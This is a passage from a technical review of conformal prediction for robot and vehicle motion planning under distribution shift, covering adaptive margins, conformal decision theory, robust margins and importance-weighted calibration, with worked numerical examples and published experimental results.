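A robot's planner also determines the angles from which its camera sees obstacles, and an object detector that works well from one angle may fail from another. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) account for this with uniform calibration in *Perceive With Confidence*. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, crosses an eight-metre-square room of chairs and uses a pre-trained network to draw a box around each chair.

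Each calibration case is a whole room. Its score is the smallest distance by which the boxes must grow so that, at every one of 400 sampled positions, they contain all the visible parts of the chairs. The planner searches over the same 400 positions, so changing its route only changes which of them the robot visits. With 400 simulated rooms and alpha = 0.15, the margin was 0.75 metres, compared with 0.05 metres for a baseline that averaged errors over positions.

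The robot can recover some of the lost space as it moves by treating a spot as free once the enlarged boxes from a single view leave it clear. As in the planner of Stamouli and colleagues, this is safe because the boxes from all views are correct simultaneously with probability at least 1 − alpha.

With the uniform method, the robot never collided in 100 new simulated rooms, though it reached the goal slightly less often than the baselines. For every alpha Mei and colleagues tried, the rate at which it mistook part of a chair for free space stayed below alpha, while the averaged baseline's rate exceeded it. When they increased the planner-induced shift, the baseline collided more often, but the uniform method remained robust.

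The margin became a problem when the chairs were rotated, because the boxes were aligned with the walls and fitted them badly. In a new calibration with rotated chairs and 812 positions, the margin rose to 1.10 metres, and the robot sometimes got stuck. With the same conformal rule, replacing the boxes with a network that predicts the shape of the occupied space raised the success rate by at least 40% and kept failures within the limit.

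On the real robot, with a 0.73-metre margin set in simulation, 90% of runs in 30 chair arrangements were safe, compared with 50% for the averaged baseline. Thirty runs are too few to confirm that the method meets its 85% target, since a robot with a true safety rate of 80% would do at least this well about 12% of the time. But the gap between the two methods is far too large to be due to chance. The guarantee also assumes that real rooms resemble the simulated ones, which Mei and colleagues made more plausible by using depth measurements instead of colour images.

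The sampled positions are another approximation, because a robot that takes a picture from a point between them could see a chair from an angle that wasn't included in calibration.

### What a person would have done

The proof in *Perceive With Confidence* also requires a static room. A chair stays in place whichever way the robot walks, so an engineer can measure the errors from 400 camera positions. The same calculation works for recorded pedestrians who ignore the vehicle, and the recorded crowds in ETH–UCY cannot react to a simulated robot.

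A pedestrian who reacts would have walked differently under each plan, but the recording contains only one of those walks, so the worst error over all plans can't be computed from the data. Taking the maximum over plans with the recorded walk held fixed protects against the planner's selection of a plan, but doesn't account for how people would have responded to the other plans.

A simulator could replay the same person, with the same intentions, against every plan and take the worst forecast error. The margin would then also cover people's reactions to the plan, but only if the simulated people respond as real ones do. Otherwise, the engineer needs a separate bound on how much people's movements can change with the policy.

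## Can a margin that adjusts itself during operation repair the loss?

An engineer who cannot bound how people will respond to a new policy can still count how often the forecasts miss while the vehicle is driving, and widen the margin when they miss too often. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a rule for doing this, with a guarantee that does not require exchangeability. Most self-adjusting margins in planning are variants of this rule.

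### The update rule

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed alpha of the quantile rule with a working level, alpha(t), that changes at every step. The computer sets the margin from alpha(t), observes the outcome and then updates the level:

alpha(t+1) = alpha(t) + gamma × (alpha − miss(t)).

miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the prediction region and 0 if it fell inside. The constant alpha is still the permitted miss rate, and gamma is a positive step size. A miss lowers the working level, which selects a higher-ranked score and widens the margin, while a hit narrows the margin a little.

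With alpha = 0.1 and gamma = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss. With 99 calibration scores, the margin starts at the 90th smallest score, and one miss moves it to the 91st. The region becomes infinite if the level falls below zero and empty if it rises above one.

### Why the long-run miss rate comes out right

Suppose M misses occur in the first T steps. When we add up the T updates, all the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves

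alpha(T) = alpha(0) + gamma × (T × alpha − M).

The level can never fall below −gamma. One miss lowers it by less than gamma, and once it is below zero the region is infinite, so the next step is a hit and the level rises again. Putting alpha(T) ≥ −gamma into the equation and rearranging gives

M/T ≤ alpha + (alpha(0) + gamma)/(gamma × T).

With alpha(0) = 0.1 and gamma = 0.01, the number of misses is at most 10% of the steps plus 11, however long the run. Coverage can therefore fall short of its target by at most 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000.

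This derivation uses no probabilities and makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from. The bound holds even if pedestrians react to the vehicle, the planner picks the plan whose cost the network underestimates most, or the margin changes the errors it is supposed to cover. However, the computer must observe each outcome before the next update. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

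For the delivery drone with ten equally good routes, a margin of 8 watt-hours was too small for 65% of the chosen routes instead of the intended 10%. The adaptive rule counts misses only on routes the drone flies, so it corrects for the planner's selection without needing to know how much energy the rejected routes would have used. With alpha = 0.1 and gamma = 0.01, and assuming every update equals its average, the miss rate falls to about 20% after 26 flights. On about ten of those flights, the drone uses more energy than the margin allowed. Uniform calibration would have avoided most of these failures, but the engineer would have had to fly every route beforehand.

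The rule also corrects excessive caution, though more slowly. The level cannot rise above 1 + gamma, so with the same settings the miss rate over the first 1,000 steps could be as low as 0.9% (9 misses), but no lower.

This second correction has a drawback around people who react to the car. In the earlier example, a wide margin kept the car far enough away that few pedestrians stepped back. Adaptive conformal inference would respond to the resulting run of hits by narrowing the margin until the car passed close enough for people to step back again. The permitted misses would then tend to occur when the car is close to someone. An engineer can prevent this by never letting alpha(t) rise above alpha. The upper bound on misses still holds, because the cap can only lower the level.

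### What an average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A planner running at 20 Hz with alpha = 0.1 may miss twice a second, or 1,200 times in a ten-minute trip. A smaller alpha reduces this number, but the bound still permits at least one miss, so it cannot rule out a collision on a particular trip.

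Misses can also cluster. Suppose a pedestrian starts running, and every forecast error then exceeds all 99 calibration scores. The level falls by 0.009 with each miss, and the margin becomes infinite only after eleven misses in a row. At 20 Hz this takes just over half a second, during which a car at 36 kilometres per hour travels about 5.5 metres. If 99 hits follow, the miss rate over the 110 steps is still exactly the intended 10%.

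Simulated crowds show this kind of clustering. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested a robot in a stream of pedestrians who crossed its route much faster than those in the training scenes. With adaptive circular regions and a 90% target, one-step coverage was 88% after 10 steps, 52% after 40 and 91% after 80. The later recovery could not undo a collision that had already happened. Part of the recovery may also reflect which runs were still going after 80 steps, since successful runs took about 70 steps on average.

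Even a planner that meets its target can come much closer to people than intended. Sheng and colleagues used adaptive regions to block unsafe actions in a grid world with recorded pedestrians, and required the robot to stay at least 0.5 grid units away from them 95% of the time. In their densest scene, with 160 to 200 pedestrians, it did so 95.1% to 96.3% of the time, but its closest approach in each run averaged 0.24 to 0.28 grid units, about half the required distance.

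With an extreme gamma, the method can achieve the target average miss rate while giving the planner few usable regions. With alpha = 0.1 and gamma = 10, a hit raises the level by 1 and a miss lowers it by 9. Starting from 0.1, a hit takes the level to 1.1, so the next region is empty and certain to miss. The level then drops to −7.9, and the next eight regions are infinite, which brings it back to 0.1. If the step at 0.1 is a miss instead, nine infinite regions follow. Either way, exactly one step in ten is a miss, but only one of the ten regions is usable. The bound is also tighter than it was for gamma = 0.01, because it allows about one additional miss instead of 11.

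### A drone and a frisbee

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule in model predictive control. It keeps the tightened constraint of Lindemann and colleagues but needs no recorded trajectories for calibration, because it calculates scores from the forecast errors observed so far in the same run.

A planner that looks ten steps ahead cannot measure the error of its ten-step forecast until ten steps later. Dixit and colleagues therefore use time-lagged scores, which at each step compare the obstacle's current position with the forecasts of that position made one step ago, two steps ago and so on. Each look-ahead has its own working level and margin. At 20 Hz, the ten-step margin responds to a change in the obstacle's motion about half a second after the first affected forecast.

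The guarantee covers only one-step errors. For longer look-aheads, the newest margin matches a forecast made several steps ago, and applying it to today's forecast requires the errors to have stayed similar since then. One-step margins are enough for the safety proof, as in the original closed-loop theorem. If the planning problem has a solution at every step, the probability of satisfying the safety constraint, averaged over the first T steps, is at least 1 − alpha minus the shortfall from the previous derivation. This is weaker than the guarantee at each step that Dixit and colleagues set out to prove.

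An infinite margin would leave the drone with no plan. The method instead uses the largest physically possible error, which is finite because an obstacle's acceleration within one step is limited. The resulting region is still certain to contain the obstacle, so the argument that the level cannot fall further still holds.

In one example, a linear predictor forecast the motion of a chaotic double pendulum, with a permitted miss rate of 10%. The actual miss rates for the four coordinates were between 0.94% and 2.36%. The regions grew and shrank with the errors but were wider than the target required, which is consistent with how slowly the rule narrows regions that are too wide.

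In the main experiment, a simulated drone had to dodge a frisbee thrown from various positions and speeds. Dixit and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of two values of alpha and compared their method with one based on an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the forecast errors as Gaussian, and one based on the bootstrap.

The adaptive planner let the frisbee come closer than the Kalman filter did, with an average closest distance of 2.9 rather than 5.3 at alpha = 0.025, and 2.7 rather than 4.3 at alpha = 0.05. But it found feasible plans in only 83.8% and 80.9% of runs at those two settings, compared with 97.1% and 97.6% for the Kalman filter and 87.4% and 90.3% for the bootstrap. When planning was feasible, the adaptive planner avoided the frisbee in 99.2% and 100% of runs, while the other two always avoided it. Over all runs, it therefore found a plan and avoided the frisbee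 83.1% and 80.9% of the time, compared with about 97% for the Kalman filter.

Dixit and colleagues attribute the infeasible runs to sudden changes in the size of the regions when gamma is too large. Their short window, which kept only the last 30 measurements, probably contributed. At alpha = 0.05, the starting margin is the largest or second-largest error in that window, so it can jump whenever one large error enters or leaves.

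The theorem also gives little protection over such a short event. If a throw lasts three seconds, the planner takes 60 steps. With alpha = 0.05 and gamma = 0.01, the bound permits a miss rate of 15%, or nine misses. The frisbee also does not react to the drone, so the experiment tests how well the margin adjusts to a linear predictor's errors on a curved flight, but not planner-induced shift.

### Choosing the step size

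A large gamma makes the margin jump about, and a small one makes it respond too slowly. Gibbs and Candès analysed this trade-off in a model where the environment switches at random between states and the calibration scores stay fixed. Let D be the average change per step in the level that would give the right coverage. If the scores otherwise match the true distribution, the average squared difference between the miss probability at a given step and alpha is at most

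D × (1 + gamma)/gamma + gamma/2.

The term with D reflects how far the level lags behind the changes, and gamma/2 reflects the noise that the updates add. The best gamma is the square root of 2D. If D is 0.00005, the best gamma is 0.01 and the bound is about 0.01. The miss probability at a typical step could then differ from alpha by about ten percentage points, even though the environment changes slowly. The model assumes that the environment changes by itself, so this result doesn't apply when people react to the margin.

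Gibbs and Candès used gamma = 0.005 in their experiments. They predicted the volatility of 12 share prices and showed results for the four where a fixed level had clearly failed. For all 12, adaptive coverage over two-year windows stayed close to the 90% target, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They found similar results for county vote totals on the night of the 2020 US presidential election. These tests are good evidence about shifts with outside causes, but the forecasts did not influence the outcomes.

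A very small gamma can leave the rule with almost no effect. Sheng and colleagues used gamma = 0.0008 with alpha = 0.05 and a window of 30 scores. The margin starts at the largest score in the window and becomes infinite only when the level falls below 1/31, which takes 24 misses in a row. Nearly all the adaptation therefore came from new errors entering the window. With these settings, the bound allows 63 misses on top of the permitted 5%, so it guarantees nothing for runs of fewer than about 67 steps.

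An engineer rarely knows in advance how quickly conditions will change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, therefore proposes running the update with several values of gamma in parallel, weighting each by its recent performance, and setting the margin from the weighted average of their levels. Dixit and colleagues used ten values between 0.0008 and 0.13 in the frisbee simulations. The high rate of infeasible runs in those simulations shows that automatic tuning did not solve the problem of jumping margins, since the weights favor values that give good coverage, regardless of whether the planner can find a path.

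### Adapting the shape and the score

The quality of the score limits what adjusting alpha(t) can achieve. In the share-price experiment, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility. When they used the raw error instead, coverage swung much further from its target, because the typical error size changed too much over time for adjustments to alpha(t) to compensate.

Li and colleagues adapt the score while the robot moves. A forecast for a pedestrian often errs more along the walking direction than across it, so a circle large enough for the larger error is wider than necessary across the path. Their method uses a running record of the size and direction of each pedestrian's past forecast errors to set the shape and orientation of an ellipse. The adaptive rule, run with several step sizes in parallel, then sets the ellipse's overall size. The method scores each new error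 with the shape used when the forecast was made, so an error cannot influence the region meant to contain it.

They tested the method with 20 simulated pedestrians in a 12-metre square, and compared it with a version that differed only in using circular regions. For pedestrians crossing the robot's route, average one-step coverage rose from 76.7% with circles to 81.4%. The average area of the regions, measured over all the coverage tests, fell by 60%. At the worst moment measured, after 40 steps, coverage rose from 52% to 74%, still far below the 90% target.

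The effect on collisions was smaller. The collision rate fell from 25.5% to 21.4% for crossing pedestrians and from 15.2% to 13.3% for pedestrians merging into one stream. When pedestrians sped up during the run, it fell from 25.1% to 24.3%, which is well within the variation between repeated trainings. In crowds like those in training, the robot with ellipses collided in 2.2% of runs, so even with the best adaptive regions, collisions were still at least six times as frequent under distribution shift.

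Two features of the design help to explain these results. Li and colleagues trained the robot's controller by reinforcement learning with a penalty for entering the regions, so the robot can still enter one when the reward is high enough. They also capped the regions' size to leave the robot room to move. The prediction error can exceed this cap, so a pedestrian can be outside even the largest region, and the long-run guarantee no longer holds.

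*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a local planner that adapts its margin only when there is evidence of a shift. After a short warm-up period, the planner measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the warm-up errors and the calibration errors. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the planner stops using the calibration quantiles and scales its margin up or down instead. After each step, it multiplies the scale by exp(kappa × (miss − alpha)), where kappa is the step size. With kappa = 0.1 and alpha = 0.1, a miss raises the scale by about 9% and a hit lowers it by 1%. The test runs only after the warm-up, so it cannot protect the robot during those first steps, and a short warm-up may not reveal a moderate shift.

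The planner also requires less confidence for later time steps. It might require 95% for the next step and reduce this steadily to 70% at the end of the horizon. This makes it easier to find a path without changing the next-step constraint, which the safety proof depends on.

Liang and colleagues keep the scale between a fixed minimum and maximum, which avoids infinite regions. Their guarantee on the average miss rate then requires that the miss rate fall steadily as the scale rises, that the maximum scale be large enough to bring it below alpha, and that the dependence between errors fade over time. Pedestrians who react to the robot can violate the first condition, for example if a wider margin makes the robot swerve and startle them. The published runs illustrate the method with three moving obstacles and include a collision by a planner without adaptive regions, but they do not show how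 often each planner succeeds.

A learned margin can also vary with the robot's surroundings. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025), a network uses 20 features, such as passage width, obstacle density and the robot's speed, to compute a margin for each point on a path. A conformal calculation then adds the same offset at every point. The engineer calibrates this offset before deployment, so it does not respond to misses. Because the features also depend on the path, a planner searching for short routes may favour points where the network sets the margin too low.

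### Adjusting the planner's caution directly

A prediction region can miss a pedestrian on the far side of a square without affecting the robot. Adaptive conformal inference still counts the miss and widens the margins, which may then block a safe path. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) removes the regions and adjusts a planner setting according to the results of the planner's decisions.

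The setting, lambda, ranges from cautious to bold, with higher values bolder. After each decision the computer observes a loss between 0 and 1, and updates the setting:

lambda(t+1) = lambda(t) + gamma × (alpha − loss(t)),

where alpha is now the permitted average loss. A loss above alpha makes the planner more cautious, and a loss below it makes the planner bolder. If lambda is the working level of a prediction region and the loss is 1 for a miss, this is adaptive conformal inference.

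An infinite region always contains the outcome, but a robot may have no action that is certain to be safe. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the planner is eventually safe, meaning that some setting lambda_safe and number of steps K exist such that whenever lambda stays at or below lambda_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most alpha, whatever the other agents do. The K steps give the robot time to brake or turn.

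If lambda starts at or above lambda_safe, then for every T ≥ K the average loss over the first T steps is at most

alpha + ((lambda(1) − lambda_safe)/gamma + K)/T.

The proof again sums the updates, then shows that lambda cannot fall more than K × gamma below lambda_safe. To fall that far, lambda would have to spend K steps at safe settings, but the average loss over those steps is at most alpha, so lambda would end them no lower than it began. For example, if lambda starts 1 above lambda_safe, gamma is 0.1 and K is 20, the average loss can exceed alpha by at most 0.03 after 1,000 steps.

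The condition is strong for a robot among people because it must hold for every possible behaviour of the other agents, including a pedestrian who walks straight at the robot for K steps. If the loss measures closeness to people and the target is demanding, a robot slower than a pedestrian cannot meet the condition. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist and that establishing one requires knowledge of the particular system. The theorem allows any pattern of forecast errors only because it assumes the engineer has already shown that enough caution always works.

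### A robot crossing a busy square

Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on one scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead videos of people on a university campus. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area among recorded pedestrians. Its objective rewarded progress towards the goal and distance from the nearest forecast pedestrian. The rule adjusted the weight on distance, and aimed for an average of at least two metres between the robot and the nearest person.

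The comparison planner steered around adaptive prediction regions with alpha = 0.01. The other planners in the table fixed the weight on distance at either zero or a high value.

| Planner | Gamma | Time to goal (s) | Closest approach (m) | Average distance (m) | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on distance | – | 8.6 | 0.16 | 4.06 | yes |
| Adaptive regions | 0 | 27.2 | 0.08 | 5.20 | yes |
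| Adaptive regions | 0.01 | 26.7 | 0.80 | 4.58 | yes |
| Adaptive regions | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.79 | 4.77 | yes |
| Adjusted caution | 50 | 20.0 | 0.61 | 3.30 | yes |
| Adjusted caution | 100 | 17.4 | 1.14 | 3.79 | no |
| Adjusted caution | 500 | 17.3 | 1.12 | 3.99 | no |
| Adjusted caution | 1,000 | 16.2 | 1.27 | 3.60 | no |
| High fixed weight | – | never arrived | 2.27 | 6.29 | no |

When the robot adjusted its caution, it reached the goal in 16 to 20 seconds, compared with 25 to 27 seconds with adaptive regions. But it avoided collisions only at the three higher step sizes, which let the weight on distance rise quickly enough when someone came near.

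The average-distance target contributed little to this success. Every planner in the table met it, including the one that gave no weight to distance and collided with a pedestrian. Even the collision-free runs came within 1.1 to 1.3 metres of someone, and an approach of 0.80 metres counted as a collision. The rule's quick response to nearby people seems to have helped instead, but the theorem does not guarantee that response.

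The adaptive regions sometimes grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that the robot had to stop, and recorded pedestrians then walked into it. The strict target of a 1% miss rate makes such stops likely. With alpha = 0.01 and gamma = 0.1, one miss lowers the working level from 0.01 to −0.089, and each hit raises it by only 0.001, so the region stays infinite for about 90 steps. Part of the difference in speed may therefore come from comparing this target with an easy distance target.

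The experiment used one scene with one start and one goal, so it cannot show how often either method collides. The pedestrians were recorded and could not react to the robot, so the experiment also does not test the theorem's most attractive feature, which is that it holds even when people react.

An average failure rate is a more natural target when there are many failures and each does little harm. Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a factory robot that picks items from a conveyor belt and fails more often as the belt speeds up. The rule adjusted the speed to keep failed grasps at 5%, which a factory can accept, and it matters little when those failures occur. Over 1,000 simulations, the rule performed as well as a controller given the best speed for that target in advance.

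### Adjusting a safety constraint

Engineers can make the eventually safe condition easier to prove by choosing a loss that the setting controls directly. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) does this with a control barrier function, a measure of clearance that the robot may reduce only at a limited rate. This rate depends on how the pedestrians are moving, so the robot needs forecasts. The method adds lambda to the constraint, so a lower lambda makes it stricter. The loss measures how much looser the constraint was than it would have been with perfect forecasts.

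Lowering lambda tightens the constraint immediately, so if the forecast errors are bounded and the constraints always have a solution, a strict enough value of lambda exists for any target, with K = 1. This guarantee limits the average gap between the two constraints. Huriot and Sibai state that it does not ensure collision avoidance.

They tested the method on two Stanford Drone scenes and counted the video frames in which the robot was in collision. In one scene, the robot had 14 collision frames without adaptation and none with strict targets of −0.4 and −0.2, but it took 19.2 seconds instead of 13.9. Looser targets gave erratic results, with 4 collision frames at 0, none at 0.2 and 18 at 0.4. The average loss came close to its target each time, so controlling it accurately was not enough to control collisions.

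Even with perfect forecasts and no adaptation, the robot spent 13 frames in collision because it could not follow the planned speeds exactly. A stricter constraint therefore helped partly by compensating for control errors, which a margin calibrated only on forecast errors would not account for.

In the other scene, adaptation with gamma = 0.1 reduced collision frames from 13 to 6, and gamma = 1 reduced them to 2 or 3, depending on how often the robot updated its forecasts. As in the frisbee simulations, larger step sizes help the margin catch up with a shift but can leave the planner with no feasible plan, and in this scene they made the constraints impossible to satisfy at some moments.

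## Can the effect of a new policy be corrected before it is deployed?

Adaptive margins widen only after the forecasts start to miss. To make the margin wide enough for the first drive, an engineer must use data from the old policy to estimate how large the errors could be under the new one. One approach enlarges the margin so that it holds for every error distribution close to the recorded one. Another gives more weight to the recorded cases that the new policy makes more likely.

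### A margin for every nearby distribution

In robust conformal prediction, the engineer specifies a distance r and computes a margin whose coverage is at least 1 − alpha for every score distribution within r of the calibration distribution. If r is a total variation distance, then by the bound from the earlier section, the margin is the quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − alpha + r. With alpha = 0.1, no finite margin can guarantee this coverage once r reaches 0.1.

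Total variation belongs to a family of distances called f-divergences, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities for each outcome. If P is the calibration distribution and Q the new one, the f-divergence is the average of f(Q/P) under P, where f is a convex function that equals zero when the ratio is 1. Choosing f(z) = |z − 1|/2 gives total variation, and f(z) = (z − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when some outcomes are much more likely under Q than under P.

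Finding the margin for an f-divergence is in general a convex optimisation problem, but the chi-squared case has a simple formula. If a margin covers a fraction p of scores under P, its lowest possible coverage under any Q within r is

p − sqrt(r × p × (1 − p)).

For a worst-case coverage of 90%, p must be about 96.1% if r = 0.1 and 99.2% if r = 1. A finite margin then requires at least 25 and 118 calibration scenes, respectively, compared with 9 without a shift. Collecting this many scenes seems feasible. However, the chi-squared divergence is infinite if the new policy can produce scores in a range where the old policy never did. Like total variation, it does not measure how far the scores move.

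The Lévy–Prokhorov distance treats small and large changes separately. Suppose we can pair scores under the old policy with scores under the new one so that the two scores in a pair differ by at most epsilon, except in a fraction rho of pairs, where they may differ by any amount. A new score can then exceed q + epsilon only if its partner exceeds q or the pair is one of the exceptions. This gives

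Q(S ≤ q + epsilon) ≥ P(S ≤ q) − rho.

The engineer therefore takes the quantile at level 1 − alpha + rho and adds epsilon. In the example with 19 pedestrian scores, the ordinary 90% margin was 0.84 metres. If every error may change by up to 10 centimetres, the margin becomes 0.94 metres. If 5% of pedestrians may also behave completely differently, the quantile rises to the largest score, 1.37 metres. The margin is then 1.37 + 0.10 = 1.47 metres, but it becomes infinite if that share rises to 6%.

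### Who supplies the distance?

All these margins depend on the stated distance, which must cover every policy the planner might adopt after calibration. Measuring this distance requires data from the new policy, which are scarce before deployment. A small sample may show how much typical errors change, but it provides little information about rare ones. If 20 test drives all look normal, the true share of unusual drives could still be nearly 14% at 95% confidence, which is too high for a finite margin at alpha = 0.1.

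In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the distance before setting a margin to allow for it. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, identifies the environment. They train a diffusion model on data from several environments to learn how forecast errors depend on this quantity. During operation, the vehicle measures the quantity, and the model generates synthetic calibration scores for that value. The margin then has to allow only for the difference between the synthetic and real scores.

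They estimate this difference from a few real trajectories or a mathematical bound based on the diffusion model's error on held-out data. For an environment without data, they pool data from the most similar known environments.

The experiment places a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two other agents in the ORCA simulator. In the original calibration data, the agents stay in their lanes. Across ten test environments, they drift sideways by increasing amounts, and the diffusion model trains on every second environment. The vehicle identifies the environment from the agents' average sideways speed during a short initial period.

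With margins computed from the original data and a 90% coverage target, a planner that did not replan often violated the safety constraint. Some violations remained with synthetic scores alone. When Rahaman and colleagues also enlarged the margins, coverage met the target in all ten environments and the planner was almost always safe. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, which is another reason not to judge a margin by collision rate alone.

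The mathematical bound limits the root-mean-square change in the errors, while the enlarged margins in the experiment allow for a maximum change. The root-mean-square change can be small even if a few errors change greatly, so the good coverage is evidence about this simulator but doesn't confirm the guarantee. Computing time is another obstacle, because a planning step with 500 to 1,000 synthetic cases took up to half a second, while the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second.

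The environments differed because the agents had different goals, and Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work. Sideways speeds measured at the start of a drive cannot show how people will respond to a manoeuvre the vehicle has not yet made.

### Giving the planned commands to the predictor

*Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this reaction by including the car's planned commands in the predictor's input. The predictor can then forecast that a pedestrian will wait if the car accelerates and cross if it brakes. If the input contains everything that pedestrians respond to, a new policy changes only how often each input occurs.

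One method divides the possible inputs into cells and calibrates each cell separately. It assumes that moving the input by one unit changes the error distribution by at most s in total variation, so the error distributions at any two inputs in a cell of diameter D differ by at most s × D. The margin for that cell uses the quantile at level 1 − alpha + s × D. For example, with alpha = 0.15, s = 0.05 per metre per second and cells one metre per second wide, the level is 0.90. With cells three metres per second wide, the level would reach 1 and there would be no finite margin.

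For a given margin, this argument works for every plan in the cell, so it doesn't matter why the planner chose a particular one. But the planner may favour cells whose margins happened to come out too small. This effect shrinks as the number of calibration cases per cell grows.

Changing the plan can move it to another cell with a different margin, so a smaller version of the circularity problem arises within each planning step. Wang and colleagues optimise the plan with fixed margins, look up the margins for the resulting plan, and repeat. If a new plan violates its own margins, their algorithm returns the previous valid plan.

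The experiments used a simulated car at a crossing, with pedestrians who react to it. Training and calibration used 200,000 cases each, and alpha was 0.15 for each step. The planner succeeded in 99.5%, 99.5% and 100% of runs with one, five and nine pedestrians, with 200 runs per setting. The adaptive method of Dixit and colleagues succeeded in 97%, 92.5% and 93.5% of runs, and its average speed was lower in all three settings. When the car's dynamics included wind resistance, both methods always succeeded, but the new planner was 22% to 31% faster.

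These results are encouraging for a planner that people react to, although the simulated pedestrians followed the same behavioural model in calibration and testing. The sensitivity s is the weak point. With s set to zero, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision, and raising s reduced this to 0.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating s from data or from physical limits on how people move. But a tiny change in a car's speed can make a pedestrian switch from waiting to crossing, and near such a switch the true sensitivity may be too high to allow a useful margin.

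When the cells were wide, the many easy cases at low speed diluted the errors at high speed, and collisions increased. Narrow cells avoid this, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities an engineer divides, and a full plan contains many commands.

### Reweighting the recorded cases

An engineer who knows how much likelier the new policy makes each recorded case doesn't have to guard against every nearby distribution. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight w(i), the probability of its input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. The new case has a weight w(new), calculated in the same way. Each calibration score then receives the share

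w(i) / (w(1) + ... + w(n) + w(new)),

and the new case's share goes to a score of infinity. The margin is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − alpha. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

The proof replaces the equal chances in the rank argument with weighted ones. Suppose we know the n + 1 cases but not which of them is the new one. Under a shift, the probability that a particular case is the new one is its share of the total weight. The engineer needs to know the weights only up to a common factor, because that factor cancels in the shares.

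In the pedestrian example, suppose the four largest of the 19 errors come from scenes with an accelerating car, and the new policy makes those scenes three times as likely relative to the others. Those four errors then have weight 3 each, and the other 15 have weight 1. If the new scene also has an accelerating car, it has weight 3 too, and the total weight is 15 + 12 + 3 = 30. The errors no larger than the margin must have a combined weight of at least 27 out of 30. This requires including the largest error, so the margin rises from 0.84 to 1.37 metres. With a relative weight of four instead of three, the margin for that scene would be infinite.

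Tibshirani and colleagues tested the rule on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections. They changed the mix of test cases and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Average coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with exact weights. Coverage also varied more between trials when weights were used, because unequal weights reduce the effective number of calibration cases. A common estimate of this number is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 19 pedestrian scenes, it is 27²/51, or about 14.

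### From single cases to whole trajectories

Off-policy prediction uses data from one policy to predict what will happen under another. For a vehicle among people who react to it, each case is a whole trajectory of states and commands. The probability of a trajectory is a product over time steps, with factors for the commands the vehicle chooses and factors for how everyone responds. If people respond to a given situation in the same way under both policies, their factors cancel in the ratio. The weight is then

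w = product over steps of (new policy's probability of the command) / (old policy's probability of the command).

An engineer can compute this weight without a model of human behaviour, as long as the records include the commands and their probabilities.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu et al., 2024) uses this cancellation to predict the joint movements of several agents when one or more of them change policy. Earlier off-policy methods predicted single numbers, such as rewards, and estimated the weights with a learned model of the outcomes. Errors in those weights can reduce coverage by up to half the average error.

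The new trajectory's own weight is also unknown, because it depends on commands the vehicle has not yet chosen. In principle, the computer would have to check every possible trajectory with its own weight. Kuipers and colleagues instead search for the largest weight within the prediction region, which gives a somewhat larger region that contains the correct region. In tests with simulated particles and racing cars, coverage was at or close to its target for predictions of up to 72 numbers at once, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target by up to 20%.

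### Why the weights break down on long trips

If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to choose each command in a 50-step trajectory, the trajectory's weight is 1.1^50, or about 117. Suppose the old policy goes straight on with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise slows down, while the new policy always goes straight on. Only about one recorded trajectory in 117 goes straight on throughout, and the others have weight zero. Of 1,000 recorded trajectories, about 8.5 are usable on average. A finite margin at alpha = 0.1 needs at least nine, so the margin would be infinite about half the time.

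The effective number of cases depends on how often large weights occur, not only on the largest possible weight. Suppose the old policy chooses between two commands with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The largest possible weight is again 117, but very few trajectories have weights near it, so the effective number of cases falls only from 1,000 to about 610. It falls to about 140 if the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and at 70% and 30% a single trajectory may have most of the total weight.

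*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. The reliability of a margin from one calibration set depends on the chi-squared divergence between the policies' input distributions and on the average weight among the alpha fraction of new cases with the largest weights, not on the single largest weight.

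The weighted rule requires overlap, meaning that the old policy could have produced anything the new one might do. A planner based on model predictive control usually outputs one exact command for each situation, so an updated version can fail this requirement. If the old planner would have braked at 2.0 metres per second squared and the new one brakes at 2.1, the new trajectory has probability zero under the old policy, and no amount of old data can correct for the change.

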